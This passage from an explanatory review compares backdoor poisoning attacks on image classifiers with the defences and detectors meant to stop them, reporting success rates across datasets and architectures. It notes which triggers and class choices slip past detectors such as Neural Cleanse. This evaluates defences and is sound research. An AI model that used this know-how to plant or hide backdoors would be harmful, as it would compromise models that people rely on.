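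The network's design also affects how well an attack works, even without a defence. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally did worse on VGG19 than on two networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers. The BadNets patch did especially well on VGG19.

### The 2025 tests on larger datasets

Abad and colleagues followed their review with more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They ran every defence with its default settings on four network designs and poisoned up to 20% of the training data.

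The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed to fool a model on many pictures. Abad and colleagues describe Narcissus as sample-specific, but like AdvDoor, it adds the same pattern to every picture. Both attacks are therefore learned and sample-agnostic, and the main difference is that only AdvDoor changes the labels.

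The attacks' success rates without any defence are essential for interpreting the results. The ranges cover the four network designs.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9–100% | 97–99% | 80–83% |
| Blended | 100% | 37–99% | 85–91% |
| WaNet | 54–99.9% | 34–48% | 48–68% |
| AdvDoor | 3–6% | 96–100% | 0–0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.1–0.2% | 47–84% | 0.2–2% |

An attack may have a low success rate after a defence because it was weak to begin with. Narcissus and AdvDoor hardly worked on MNIST and ImageNet-1K, so those experiments can't show whether a defence stops them. Narcissus did poorly on ImageNet-1K partly because each class is such a small share of the data that poisoning a whole class still gives a very low poisoning rate. WaNet worked less than half the time on CIFAR-100, although it had worked almost every time on CIFAR-10 in Nguyen and Tran's tests.

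On MNIST, the type of trigger (patch, blend or warp) made little difference. Two defences, NAD and PDB, cut the attack success rate for all three to about 10–18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. NAD fine-tunes the finished model, while PDB has the victim plant their own defensive backdoor during training.

The trigger mattered more on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB cut the success rate of patches and other simple added patterns to 1% or less, with clean accuracy of 60–70%. Narcissus was harder to remove. Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the victim can replace, achieved the best compromise, with a success rate of about 22% for Narcissus and clean accuracy of about 53%. Two other defences stopped Narcissus only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%.

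Even the simplest trigger can defeat a defence. Incompatibility clustering, which is meant to separate poisoned training images from clean ones, left the BadNets patch with a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet-1K, the defence mattered far more than the trigger. Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, cut the success rates of BadNets, Blended and WaNet to 0.7% or less and kept clean accuracy at about 71%. Every other defence either left a working backdoor in most tests or ruined the classifier. NAD, one of the best defences on the smaller datasets, reduced clean accuracy to about 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes.

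On CIFAR-100, Metasift left models with an average accuracy of 12.6% even without any poisoned data, compared with about 80% for models trained without a defence. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably make several defences look worse than they are. A victim who tuned each defence to the dataset might see smaller reversals.

On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average attack success rate to about 7% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

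### Are learned or sample-specific triggers harder to defend against?

Neither property consistently makes a backdoor harder to detect or remove. Abad and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a newer detector called BAN on ten poisoned models per setting. The detectors generally found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. AdvDoor and Narcissus both use learned patterns, so that can't explain the difference. It may instead come from Narcissus's correct labels or from the way its pattern exaggerates features of the target class.

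Triggers are harder for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct when the changes they make depend on the picture, as its results on WaNet and colour filters show. UNICORN and DeBackdoor largely overcame this difficulty. There is less evidence on learned sample-specific triggers, because BackdoorBench's written analysis gives no results for LIRA and the 2025 experiments didn't include it. The main evidence comes from DeBackdoor's tests, which covered detection but not removal.

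The choice of which classes to attack can affect detection more than the choice of trigger. Popovic and colleagues compared backdoors that work on images of every class with backdoors that work on images of only one. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 90% of the every-class patch backdoors but only 7% of the single-class ones. For Blended, its detection rate fell from 70% to 2%. DeBackdoor detected 88% of the single-class patch backdoors and 97% of the single-class Blended ones. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for older methods from the paper on another detector, FreeEagle.

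The poisoning rate matters too, though averages over several attacks can mislead. For spectral signatures, a defence that looks for unusual groups of training images, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95.3% at 20%. For NAD, it fell from 33.2% at 1% to 20.5% at 5%. The exclusion of Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to remove, from the averages at 5% and 20% could explain much of that fall. Narcissus is a clean-label attack on one class, and each CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the data, so its poisoning rate can't go above 1%.

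Results also vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence, with the same network, dataset and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Small differences between triggers in a single run are therefore weak evidence that one is harder to remove than another.
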